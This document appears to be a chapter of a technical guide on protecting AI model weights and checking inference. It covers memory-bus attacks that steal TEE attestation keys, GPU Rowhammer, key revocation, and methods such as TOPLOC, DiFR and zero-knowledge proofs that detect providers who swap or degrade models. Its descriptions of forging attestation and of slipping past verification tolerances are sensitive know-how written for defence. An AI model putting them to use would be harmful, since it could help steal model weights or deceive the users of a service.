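The owner also has to put the rule where the necessary details are available. Intel's policies can test a GPU's firmware and driver versions together, so they can forbid the bad pair directly. Trustee appraises the CPU and GPU under separate policies, so a rule about a particular CPU with a particular GPU belongs in its third policy, which receives both results. If the verifier sends the key server only a pass for each device, the key server cannot apply any such rule, so the owner has to get the rule into the verifier's policy.

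## What physical attacks and vendor trust leave exposed

Even the strictest key-release policy works only if nothing but a genuine chip can sign the evidence. In autumn 2025, university researchers showed that anyone with physical access to an Intel server and about $1,000 of equipment could steal the signing key and forge that evidence.

### Four attacks on server memory

All the attacks use a small device placed between a processor and its memory modules. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, put the cost of the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000. Both worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the work to DDR5, which current servers use. *DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), describes a device, built from $159 of parts, that can also interfere with DDR5 memory.

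| Attack and date | Memory | Products affected | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Stole an attestation key |
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Read and changed protected memory on SGX |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Stole an Intel attestation key, and a program's keys on AMD |
| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Forged the launch measurement of a TDX virtual machine |

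Chuang and colleagues extracted the Intel key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, and could then sign attestation reports for software that had no protection. An earlier study had estimated that the equipment for a physical attack cost around $170,000, which made it easier to dismiss such attacks as a laboratory problem.

The most important result for AI is that Chuang and colleagues passed off an Nvidia GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a chat interface for a language model outside any TEE that still passed attestation for Nvidia's confidential mode. They did not have to break the GPU because, they told SecurityWeek (*New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*), Nvidia's scheme uses the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor.

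The AMD result was narrower because the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, which exposes that machine's secrets but doesn't let an attacker forge AMD's attestation evidence. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach them.

AMD is vulnerable too. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack that lets a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestation reports using software alone, and XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents another. AMD fixed Fabricked with new firmware, so a verifier can protect itself by rejecting older versions, but firmware updates can't fix the memory-bus attacks.

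### What one stolen key does to a mixed fleet

In the composite procedure described earlier, the CPU's quote attests to the driver, the public key *p* and the connection to the GPUs. Someone with a stolen Intel key can forge a quote covering all three and attach genuine reports from GPUs somewhere else. Every signature is valid, so the key server encrypts the weights' decryption key to the thief's public key.

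The thief can use a second-hand server, without access to any machine in the owner's fleet, as long as the owner's policy accepts that type of processor from anywhere.

The software company in the earlier example accepted 36 configurations, 18 on each of two CPU platforms. If one platform is Intel TDX, a single stolen key puts all 18 of its configurations in doubt, including those with accelerators that nobody has attacked. The company's work on firmware and driver pairings doesn't prevent this, because the thief can copy the approved measurements for the virtual machine and get the GPU reports from uncompromised hardware.

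The rule that a pool is only as safe as its weakest chip therefore also applies to CPU platforms. Adding a CPU platform to the accepted list can make forgery easier but never harder. Accelerators that rely on the CPU to report for them are the most exposed. A design such as Graphcore's ITX, where the owner sends keys directly to the accelerator and trusts nothing on the host, would remain secure even if an attacker stole a CPU key.

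### What the makers promise and what buyers assume

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. For WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, and pointed to a 2021 paper in which it had already described the limits of its memory encryption. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says AMD plans no mitigation. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

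Vendors sometimes fix attacks that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access, and AMD released firmware fixes for it in December 2025. Whether a vendor acts seems to depend a good deal on whether firmware can solve the problem.

Chipmakers have been fairly open about this limit, but many buyers have built systems that ignore it. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain networks that let any machine with valid attestation join, wherever it was. These networks used TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, even though the chipmakers were relying on the operator to guard the hardware.

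AI services have made the same assumption. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that rents out GPUs belonging to anonymous, unverified owners. Two of the paper's authors work at Intel. The service puts the GPU's report inside the TDX quote, ties each virtual machine to one internet address and repeats attestation about every 72 minutes. These precautions are sensible against an owner who attacks through software, but one who has stolen the processor's key can answer every new challenge from the same address.

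The makers' position is more reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, because large cloud companies guard their buildings well. The hospital's specification put people with physical access out of scope for that reason. But standard evidence doesn't show which building a machine is in, so the hospital has no proof that the machine it is connected to is in a guarded one.

### Rowhammer on GPUs

Attackers can exploit a weakness in GPU memory without touching the machine. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports that the GPUBreach attack took over a host computer through an RTX A6000, an Nvidia workstation card. The researchers also changed a single instruction in an Nvidia library, which reduced the accuracy of image-recognition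 models from as much as 80% to roughly zero. A measurement taken before launch would not reveal such a change.

Nvidia had recommended error-correcting memory as a defence. In August 2026, the same group disclosed GPUThor, an attack that defeats it on four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*. All four use GDDR6 memory and belong to the Ampere generation, which came before Nvidia's confidential mode. TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA* reports that the researchers think the A100 data centre GPU is also exposed, and that chips with HBM3, HBM3e or GDDR7 memory might be. They did not demonstrate the attack on any of those, so nobody has yet shown that it works on an H100 or a B200.

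### Guarding the machine and proving where it is

No update can remove the memory-bus weakness from existing processors, so the most useful defence today is keeping attackers away from the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, lists armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. It also puts the time needed for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes, so a brief lapse in physical security could be enough for an attack.

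The relying party then needs proof that the machine is inside such a building. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The verifier checks the chipmaker's evidence and then looks for a certificate from the organisation with the same identifier. An attacker who steals the key from a server at home can forge that server's measurements but still fails this check. The chipmaker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from, and the organisation has not certified that processor.

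The check adds about 5 milliseconds. The design by Rezabek and colleagues needs a signed report from a TPM, which takes 300 to 550 milliseconds but gives the verifier a second root of trust. Sakurai's tool covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors but not accelerators, so the owner still has to establish that the GPUs are in the same machine.

Intel and AMD have their own versions. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work much like Sakurai's certificates, but only for Intel's TEEs. AMD can give a cloud company a signing key, so that a report shows which company's machine produced it. AMD intends this for cloud companies, so a hospital with its own servers probably couldn't use it.

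The Ritual engineer found that Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a virtual machine is running in Azure, but Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines had no equivalent. Because Google publishes its firmware, an attacker could run it outside Google's data centers and produce evidence that looks the same. Google was reportedly working on a fix.

Proof of custody may also help protect attested connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports research showing that attackers can divert such a connection to a compromised machine. Sakurai argues that diversion matters much less if the verifier accepts only machines that attackers cannot physically reach.

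None of this stops people inside the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government-compelled access as threats. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain by attacking its own customers. That is a good argument about the company's own choices, but it applies little to a bribed contractor and not at all to a secret legal order. A model owner worried about those risks needs its own guarded space, inspection of machines on arrival and tamper-evident seals.

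### Revoking a stolen key

If a thief uses a stolen key carefully, verifiers can't tell the forged evidence from real evidence, and the server it came from may be outside any secure data center. Someone has to notice the theft and convince the chipmaker, which then has to revoke the certificate, and every verifier has to fetch the new revocation list. This can take a long time. In 2022, some vulnerable platforms kept their trusted status for months after researchers had published the flaws, according to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

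Revoking one key also removes only one machine. The thief can buy another server and repeat the attack for perhaps a few thousand dollars in total. Intel could instead revoke every processor of the affected generations, but that would cut off all honest customers too. Since Intel considers the attack out of scope, it has little reason to do so.

An owner can act faster if it keeps its own list of accepted machines. Sakurai's design lets the organisation withdraw its certificate without waiting for the chipmaker, which also helps when it sells an old server. Intel's scheme handles resale similarly, because a factory reset gives the machine a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless.

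Revocation only prevents future key releases, whichever list the owner uses. The owner should therefore log the processor identifier with every key it releases, so that it can later work out which releases a stolen key might have affected.

### Better memory encryption

The lasting remedy is a stronger encryption engine in the processor. Today's server TEEs encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext every time, which leaks information to someone watching the memory. They also don't guarantee that the processor is reading the latest value, a property called freshness. Old data still decrypts correctly, so encryption alone doesn't reveal that someone has substituted it.

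Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger protection, but Chuang and colleagues note that it covered only 512 megabytes of memory, compared with up to a terabyte on servers. Allen and colleagues say chipmakers deliberately gave up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for very low overhead. Returning to the old design is not an option for large models because 512 megabytes is far too little memory.

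Some Intel processors offer a mode that adds integrity protection, which detects altered data. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but it only partly protects against DDRop. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it would stop an attacker from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but not from forging the measurement of a virtual machine that the attacker had started. For a key server, this forgery is just as bad as tampering, because a back-doored virtual machine could pass as the approved one and request the weights.

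Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption engine with an update, so buyers will have to wait for new processors. Even then, an owner gets the full benefit only after removing the old processors from its list of accepted hardware.

### Keys from two makers

A server with an Intel CPU and Nvidia GPUs has keys from both companies, but TEE.fail shows that an attacker doesn't need to defeat both. The key server requires two signatures but sends the secret only to the virtual machine, so anyone who can impersonate the virtual machine gets the secret.

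To benefit from using a second manufacturer, the owner would have to split the key that decrypts the weights. One half would go to the CPU's TEE and the other directly to the accelerator, encrypted so that the CPU could not read it. Nvidia's current design doesn't support this, because the driver in the virtual machine shares session keys with the GPU. The TPM approach is closer to what is available now. It would require a thief to have both a stolen CPU key and a TPM that the cloud company had certified.

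### What the manufacturer can still do

The chipmaker could impersonate a processor without physical access to it, even if the building is secure, the memory encryption is perfect and the machine is on the approved list. According to Sakurai, the maker of a TEE knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives that key.

Lists of identifiers don't stop a chipmaker from forging a report. If the chipmaker knows the secret of a processor on the cloud company's list, it can sign a report with that processor's identifier, and the organisation's certificate will match. A TPM from a different maker would make the forgery harder, because the chipmaker would not hold the TPM's key.

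The Ritual engineer suggests that a government could defeat the TEE by ordering the chipmaker to hand over its keys and the cloud company to give access to the traffic. In the United States, a national security letter can demand records and forbid the recipient from telling the customer, and the government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The engineer calls the scenario speculative and cites no public case, but a foreign government or a hospital under strict privacy law still has reason to ask which countries' courts have power over both companies.

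A maker could reduce the risk by having each chip generate its own key internally and certifying only the public half. The maker then could not copy an existing chip's key, but it could still certify a fake chip or sign malicious firmware. Every design discussed so far therefore requires some trust in the maker.

### Keys that cannot be replaced

Intel, AMD and Nvidia sign attestation evidence with ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. Intel uses a 256-bit curve, and AMD and Nvidia use 384-bit curves. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key, which anyone can read in the device's certificate. The longer curves would not help much.

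US agencies have urged organisations to move to quantum-resistant cryptography, and NIST published its first standards for quantum-resistant algorithms in August 2024. A server bought today may run for years, and some of its cryptography is much easier to update than the rest.

The most urgent part to fix is the encrypted exchange in which the key server releases the key to the weights, because an operator can record it now and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. It is also the easiest part to change, because the program generates the key *p* in software and the developer can replace it with a quantum-resistant one in an ordinary update. The session between the driver and the GPU also starts with a vulnerable key exchange, but the owner has to wait for Nvidia to replace it.

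Attestation signatures are less urgent, because a forged signature in 2035 cannot extract a secret from a session in 2026. If the fused secret is suitable, new firmware could derive a quantum-resistant signing key from it, and the maker could certify the new key. Where the maker doesn't know the secret, the chip would have to sign the new key with its old one while people can still trust the old signature.

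An accelerator's boot code is fixed in the chip and checks the maker's signature on the first firmware that loads. If the boot code accepts only a signature scheme that attackers have broken, they can sign their own firmware. No later update can repair the check, so the owner would have to replace the chip. Buyers who expect to keep an accelerator for many years should ask the maker which signature schemes its boot code accepts, as well as which one signs the attestation evidence.

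## Checking results when chips compute differently

Attestation can't detect a genuine chip that miscalculates, or a substituted model if the attacker signs the attestation with a stolen key. Repeating the computation on another machine and comparing the results can catch both. The comparison is difficult because two chips that work correctly seldom produce exactly the same numbers when running the same model.

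### Why the numbers differ

A chip rounds after every floating-point addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that it can represent only the even ones. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 falls halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is 0, which is 16,777,216. The same three numbers therefore have two totals:

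- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216 + 1 = 16,777,216
- 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,216 + 2 = 16,777,218

Language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits, where the same thing happens at 256. Kernels usually add in 32 bits and round the total to 16, which reduces the errors but doesn't remove them. In the small program traced earlier, each number in the matrix product is a sum of 512 terms, and each chip divides these sums among its cores differently.

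*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) identifies other causes on Nvidia GPUs. A fused operation can multiply and add with one rounding instead of two. The circuits for matrix multiplication add terms in groups (of eight on an A100), and the grouping differs between GPU generations. GPUs also use their own lookup tables to approximate functions such as exponentials. In Cankaya's tests, the number format made the largest difference, followed by the software for attention layers and then the GPU model.

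Automatic tuning adds to the variation. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues ran the same search for the fastest kernel settings on Nvidia A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. The resulting settings matched across all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the settings for one of the nine shapes.

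Results can vary even on a single machine, because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified changes in batch size as the main reason the same request gets different answers. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the parts. The order of addition therefore depends on how busy the server is. Cankaya found that the number of other requests affected the results, but their content did not.

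### From a rounding error to a different answer

A language model scores every possible next token. At temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Suppose one chip scores "Queens" at 21.40 and "New" at 21.36, but rounding on a second chip shifts the gap by 0.06, so that "New" leads by 0.02. The second chip outputs "New" and computes every later token from text that differs from the first chip's.

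Cooper and colleagues found such close calls, with a gap below 0.1, at about 1% of positions, or around ten in an answer of 1,000 tokens. Changing the GPU typically shifted the gap by 0.063 in ordinary 16-bit computation. Depending on the model and the benchmark, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. Higher precision reduces the number of changed tokens only in proportion to the rounding errors, so errors ten times smaller change about a tenth as many tokens.

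Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight saying "New York City". Both are true, so comparing the texts word for word would have raised a false alarm.

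A service can therefore aim for results that are repeatable on one kind of chip, identical across different chips, or equal within a stated tolerance.

### Repeatable on one kind of chip

Thinking Machines Lab made results repeatable with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers to a prompt about Richard Feynman were identical. The matrix multiplication kernels ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's library. In a test of 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B, total time rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better attention kernel.

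LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang that builds on this work, and according to *Vosti* (2026), vLLM and DeepSeek have added related modes. But *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs repeatable results can force its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. It instead generates tokens with the fast kernels, replays them in a fixed order of addition, and goes back wherever the results differ. *Detent* (2026) keeps the batch-invariant kernels but chooses among them independently of the batch, and runs at close to normal speed.

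These methods don't make different chips produce matching results. *BlockLock* (2026), another design of this kind, states that its guarantee covers one deployment and that each GPU architecture counts as a separate one.

Cankaya instead leaves the fast kernels unchanged and records the conditions their results depend on. Unmodified inference software gave identical bits every time as long as five things stayed the same: the GPU model, the exact weights, the way the GPUs divide the work, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Two A100s rented from different companies matched exactly. A few kernels for models with integer weights were exceptions, because their cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Of the five conditions, only the batch size changes from step to step, and recording it takes one integer per step.

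### Identical across chips

To get the same bits from different GPUs, engineers have to fix every choice that normally varies. Cooper and colleagues did this for a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Their kernels use only the basic multiply-and-add instruction, which follows a published standard, and avoid the specialised matrix circuits. The kernels' settings depend only on the shapes of the matrices, and the kernels add partial sums in a fixed order.

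All seven test multiplications matched bit for bit on the A100, L40S and H100. In full runs of three models on four benchmarks, the text was also identical on all three GPUs, except for one problem in one of the 12 model-benchmark combinations (0.08% of that benchmark). The researchers traced the difference to an attention kernel on the H100 that they had not replaced, and the final answer was still the same.

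The kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method that also computes in 32 bits. LayerCast is an easy baseline to beat, because most services compute in 16 bits on matrix circuits that these kernels do not use. Cooper and colleagues also describe exact agreement between chips from different makers as an open problem.

A verifier can instead imitate the original chip in software. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the GPU's matrix multiplication on a CPU, and Cankaya emulated whole layers of the model Qwen3-4B for the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In the attention test, all 71 million intermediate values matched. The service can keep its fast kernels, but someone has to build a precise model of each chip and each kernel library. Cankaya's emulator covers only Nvidia chips, though other researchers have measured how AMD's matrix circuits add numbers.

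Emulation is slow, so the verifier checks a random sample of answers. If a provider misreports a fraction *p* of its answers and the verifier checks *k* answers, the chance of catching at least one misreported answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. With *p* = 0.1% and *k* = 3,200, the chance is 96%. Based on Cankaya's estimates, emulating 3,200 typical requests a day to a large model would keep at least 30 server CPUs busy.

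### Re-running with a tolerance

Most verifiers will not have an exact emulator, so they need a test that tolerates the rounding differences that arise in honest computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compact fingerprint of the model's internal numbers.

1. While generating an answer, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens. Large values are the least sensitive to rounding.
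2. The provider packs the values and their positions into 258 bytes and sends them with the answer.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in one pass. This is much faster than generating the answer, and one changed token can't throw off the rest of the comparison.
4. The verifier compares the values. The answer fails if the exponents, which give the rough size of each number, differ in more than 38 of the 128 places, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

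The team tested three models on A100s and on one or two RTX 4090 gaming cards. Honest runs had at most 20 mismatched exponents across these GPUs, and at most 28 across different attention software. A hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches, and swapping the model caused at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, but a provider can still fool it by generating the answer with a cheaper model and then running the real model once over the text to produce the fingerprints.

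*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) closed that gap by checking the choice of tokens. Services usually pick tokens with some randomness, generated from a starting number called a seed. If the provider and the verifier share the seed, they should nearly always pick the same token, and in the tests more than 98% matched. For each token, the verifier calculates how much higher its own choice scores than the provider's. The difference is zero when they agree. The verifier then averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

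This adds no work for the provider, because the text is the evidence. The tests covered three models on A100 and H200 GPUs. The researchers measured detection on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, at a false alarm rate of 1%. When a model's weights had been cut to 4 bits each, the method scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler saving, storing the model's working memory of the conversation (the KV cache) in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second version compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does, and needs only two tokens to spot 4-bit weights. It doesn't check how the provider picked the tokens, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions for critical work.

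### What a wide margin lets through

Any tolerance wide enough to accept the normal differences between chips also accepts dishonest changes of the same size. If a third type of chip produced 70 mismatched exponents in honest runs, TOPLOC's limit would have to rise above 70, and a run with the instruction about tacos could then pass the check.

Karvonen and colleagues measured this effect. When the verifier used the same H200 setup as the provider, it detected every change they tried on the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they pooled results from A100s and H200s into one honest baseline, the test still detected 4-bit weights and the 8-bit cache. But averaging the scores no longer revealed the two smallest changes, which were a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 and a bug that picked randomly between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare large differences restored much of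 the lost sensitivity.

Checking also takes more evidence when the chips differ. To detect the 8-bit cache with a score of 0.999, the fingerprint method needed 0.28 bytes per token between two H200s, but 7.25 bytes when an A100 generated the text and an H200 checked it. TOPLOC needed 0.56 bytes per token between two H200s and 32 bytes with the A100 and H200.

Differences in software can widen the margin as much as differences in hardware. On this model, running the same weights with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM changed the results about as much as using the 8-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main baseline because a verifier who included them would also have had to accept the 8-bit cache. Ong and colleagues report a similarly small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and they expect minor changes to the prompt or the weights to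 be hard to detect.

The best remedy is a separate tolerance for each pair of chips and software builds. A single tolerance for the whole pool must be wide enough for the two chips that differ most, so a dishonest provider could deviate by that much on every chip. The verifier should also remeasure the differences after software updates. Cankaya found that moving from version 11.8 of Nvidia's CUDA software to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

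### Settling disputes between providers

If honest results match exactly, a user with little computing power can settle a disagreement between two providers. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), from the company Gensyn, presents a procedure for this, which works roughly as follows for inference.

1. The client gives the same job to at least two providers and accepts the answer if they agree.
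2. If they disagree, each provider sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the model, in a fixed order.
3. A referee, who can be the client, finds the first operation where the hashes differ.
4. If the providers agree on that operation's inputs but not its output, the referee recomputes it and rejects the provider that got it wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

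For training, the referee first narrows the dispute to one training step. The procedure needs no tolerance. It always accepts the right answer if at least one provider is honest, but it can accept a wrong one if all the providers collude.

If their results didn't match exactly, honest providers with different GPUs would accuse each other. Gensyn's RepOps library prevents this by performing each sum in a fixed order while computing many sums in parallel. Arun and colleagues tested it on four Nvidia GPUs: a T4, an RTX 3090 and two versions of the A100. With RepOps, inference for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 58% longer on an A100 and 218% longer on a T4. An 8-billion-parameter model took 98% longer on the larger A100, so two providers running it would together use about four times the computing of one ordinary run. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and models that fit on one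 GPU, which rules out most large services. *EigenAI* (2026) also settles disputes by exact re-execution, and warns that a single differing bit would make honest and dishonest providers indistinguishable.

*TAO* (2025) combines the dispute procedure with a tolerance, so providers can keep their ordinary kernels. It measures in advance how much each operation's result varies between accelerators. Once a dispute is narrowed to one operation, a mathematical limit on rounding error or a committee vote settles it. The method added about 0.3% to response times on Qwen3-8B. Because the tolerance is set for one operation at a time, it doesn't have to allow for rounding errors that build up through the model.

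### Zero-knowledge proofs

All these methods require a verifier or a second provider to have a copy of the weights, which the owner of a secret model will not share. A zero-knowledge proof removes this requirement. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, it produces a proof that the committed model gave that output, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

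The difficulty is that making the proof takes a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B. The proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.36 seconds to check. With the paper's own method, checking takes 12 milliseconds, but the method reveals some of the model's internal values and rests on weaker assumptions than standard cryptography. FlashProve, a newer system, takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU to make a proof as the server takes to read the same text. *Sable* (2026) produces a 135-mebibyte proof for 4,096 tokens. That proof takes 19 seconds to check on one CPU core and doesn't hide the model's internal values.

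FlashProve and Sable both prove the output of an integer version of the model. Integers add up to the same total in any order, so the proof avoids rounding differences. But the server normally runs the floating-point version, which can pick a different token when the top candidates have almost equal scores, and then an honest provider can't prove the answer it gave.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves the floating-point computation itself. The server runs normally and records intermediate results. Afterwards, a separate program picks parts of the computation at random and proves that each part's result follows from its recorded inputs, within the rounding error allowed for that operation. Song checked much of the security argument in the proof assistant Lean. In tests with five models on a Blackwell GPU, about 3.8 million checks rejected no honest results.

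Random sampling also leaves a tolerance that a provider could exploit. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that common ways of cheating, such as swapping the model or shrinking all its weights, affect far more than half. Lowering this limit from one half to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes each proof about 6.6 times as much work. Even with a limit of one half and a weaker security setting, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. Song has also not finished proving that this faster version keeps the weights secret.

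| Method | Tested on | Reported accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | A100, RTX 4090 | No errors in its tests | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus one pass by the verifier |
| DiFR, tokens only | A100, H200 | Above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens | One pass by the verifier |
| Verde with RepOps | T4, RTX 3090, two A100s | Right answer if one provider is honest | A second provider; 58–218% more time for Llama inference |
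| Cankaya's CPU emulation | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | No differing bits in the layers tested | At least 30 CPUs for 3,200 requests a day |
| FlashProve-Next | Mainly a Blackwell RTX 6000D | No honest results rejected; cheating below the limit can pass | 450 seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model |

### Using recomputation with attestation

Attestation provides evidence of which code a machine loaded, and recomputation tests the result. Recomputing on a second chip can expose a faulty circuit, a flipped bit in memory, or a compiler bug that the second chip's software doesn't share. But a correct answer doesn't show that the operator couldn't read the prompt or copy the weights. Song states that the proof doesn't establish which GPU did the work.

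Each method also strengthens the other. Attested evidence can identify the GPU model, the software and the weights, which are three of the five things Cankaya's method needs. The measured program can add signed records of the batch size and the division of work. The verifier can then use the narrow tolerance for that chip, or an exact emulator, and a provider can't claim to be using a noisier chip to get a wider tolerance.

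In the hospital example, make B was to recompute a sample of make A's answers on anonymised cases. The two texts will often differ for harmless reasons, so the hospital should have make B read make A's finished answer and score it, as DiFR does, rather than compare the texts. The tests of TOPLOC, DiFR and RepOps all used Nvidia GPUs, so if A and B come from different makers, the hospital can't use a published threshold. It would first have to run several thousand known cases on both and measure the normal difference.

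When an answer fails the check, the hospital can rerun the request on another machine of make A with the same build and the recorded batch size. If the kernels are repeatable, the two runs should match bit for bit. If the runs differ, the likely causes are a faulty chip or a false record. If they match, the problem is probably the tolerance or a bug in one of the builds.

If 1% of answers are wrong and the test recognises them, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is enough to discover a recurring fault, but it does little to protect a patient whose record was not in the sample. If a diagnosis could lead to surgery, the hospital would need to recompute it before anyone acts on it.

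## Moving a live service to another chip: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute, Apple's attested AI service, handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that are too demanding for the device. It started in 2024 on servers built around Apple's chips. On 8 June 2026, Apple extended it to Google Cloud, using servers with Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's own servers are still in use, and the Google Cloud servers run new features that need complex reasoning or let the model operate other software.

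### The 2024 design

Apple set five requirements for the service, which it explained in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*.

1. Stateless computation: the service uses a person's data only to answer the request, and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs.
2. Enforceable guarantees: technical measures enforce every promise, and no promise depends on outside components such as load balancers.
3. No privileged runtime access: staff cannot get around the protections, even during an outage.
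4. Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after one chosen person without attacking the whole system.
5. Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the live servers run the same software.

Apple relied heavily on its own chips to meet these requirements, though none of them refers to a chip. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside each chip, loads a list of permitted programs that Apple has signed for that particular server. Nothing can add to the list while the server is running, which also rules out compiling new code. According to Apple, attestation therefore covers all the code on the server. The Secure Enclave also generates a new disk encryption key at every restart and never stores it, so a restart makes everything on the data disk unreadable.

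A request goes through these steps.

1. The phone asks a load balancer for servers and gets a short list of those likely to be free. The load balancer learns which model the phone needs, but not whose phone it is.
2. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares the server's signed measurements with a public log of Apple's releases.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.
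4. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address. It carries a single-use credential that proves it is valid without identifying the user.
5. A server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data.

The credential uses an RSA blind signature. In the basic version, the phone hides the credential *m* by multiplying it by *r*ᵉ, where *r* is a random number and *e* is the signer's public exponent. The signer raises the product to its private exponent *d*, which gives *m*ᵈ × *r* (all the arithmetic is modulo the signer's public number). The phone divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on a credential the signer has never seen.

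The short list of servers limits the damage from a break-in. If each phone encrypts its request to five servers out of 1,000, one compromised server can read about 0.5% of requests, and the attacker can't choose whose.

### What carried over and what Apple had to replace

Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that all five requirements stay the same on Google Cloud. The relay, the anonymous credentials, the short list of servers and the public log can work with any chip. But Apple had to replace everything the Secure Enclave did, on machines that Google owns and operates.

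| | Apple's servers, 2024 | Google Cloud, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Secure Enclave and Secure Boot, both Apple's | Titan, Intel and Nvidia hardware, with at least two vendors for sensitive components |
| Isolation | Locked-down operating system, with separate processes for risky tasks | Confidential virtual machines on TDX, with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode |
| Software control | Secure Enclave loads Apple's signed list; no compiling at run time | Apple approves all the service's software; enforcement not described in detail |
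| Published binaries | Every production release | Promised for every release, plus an open-source host stack |
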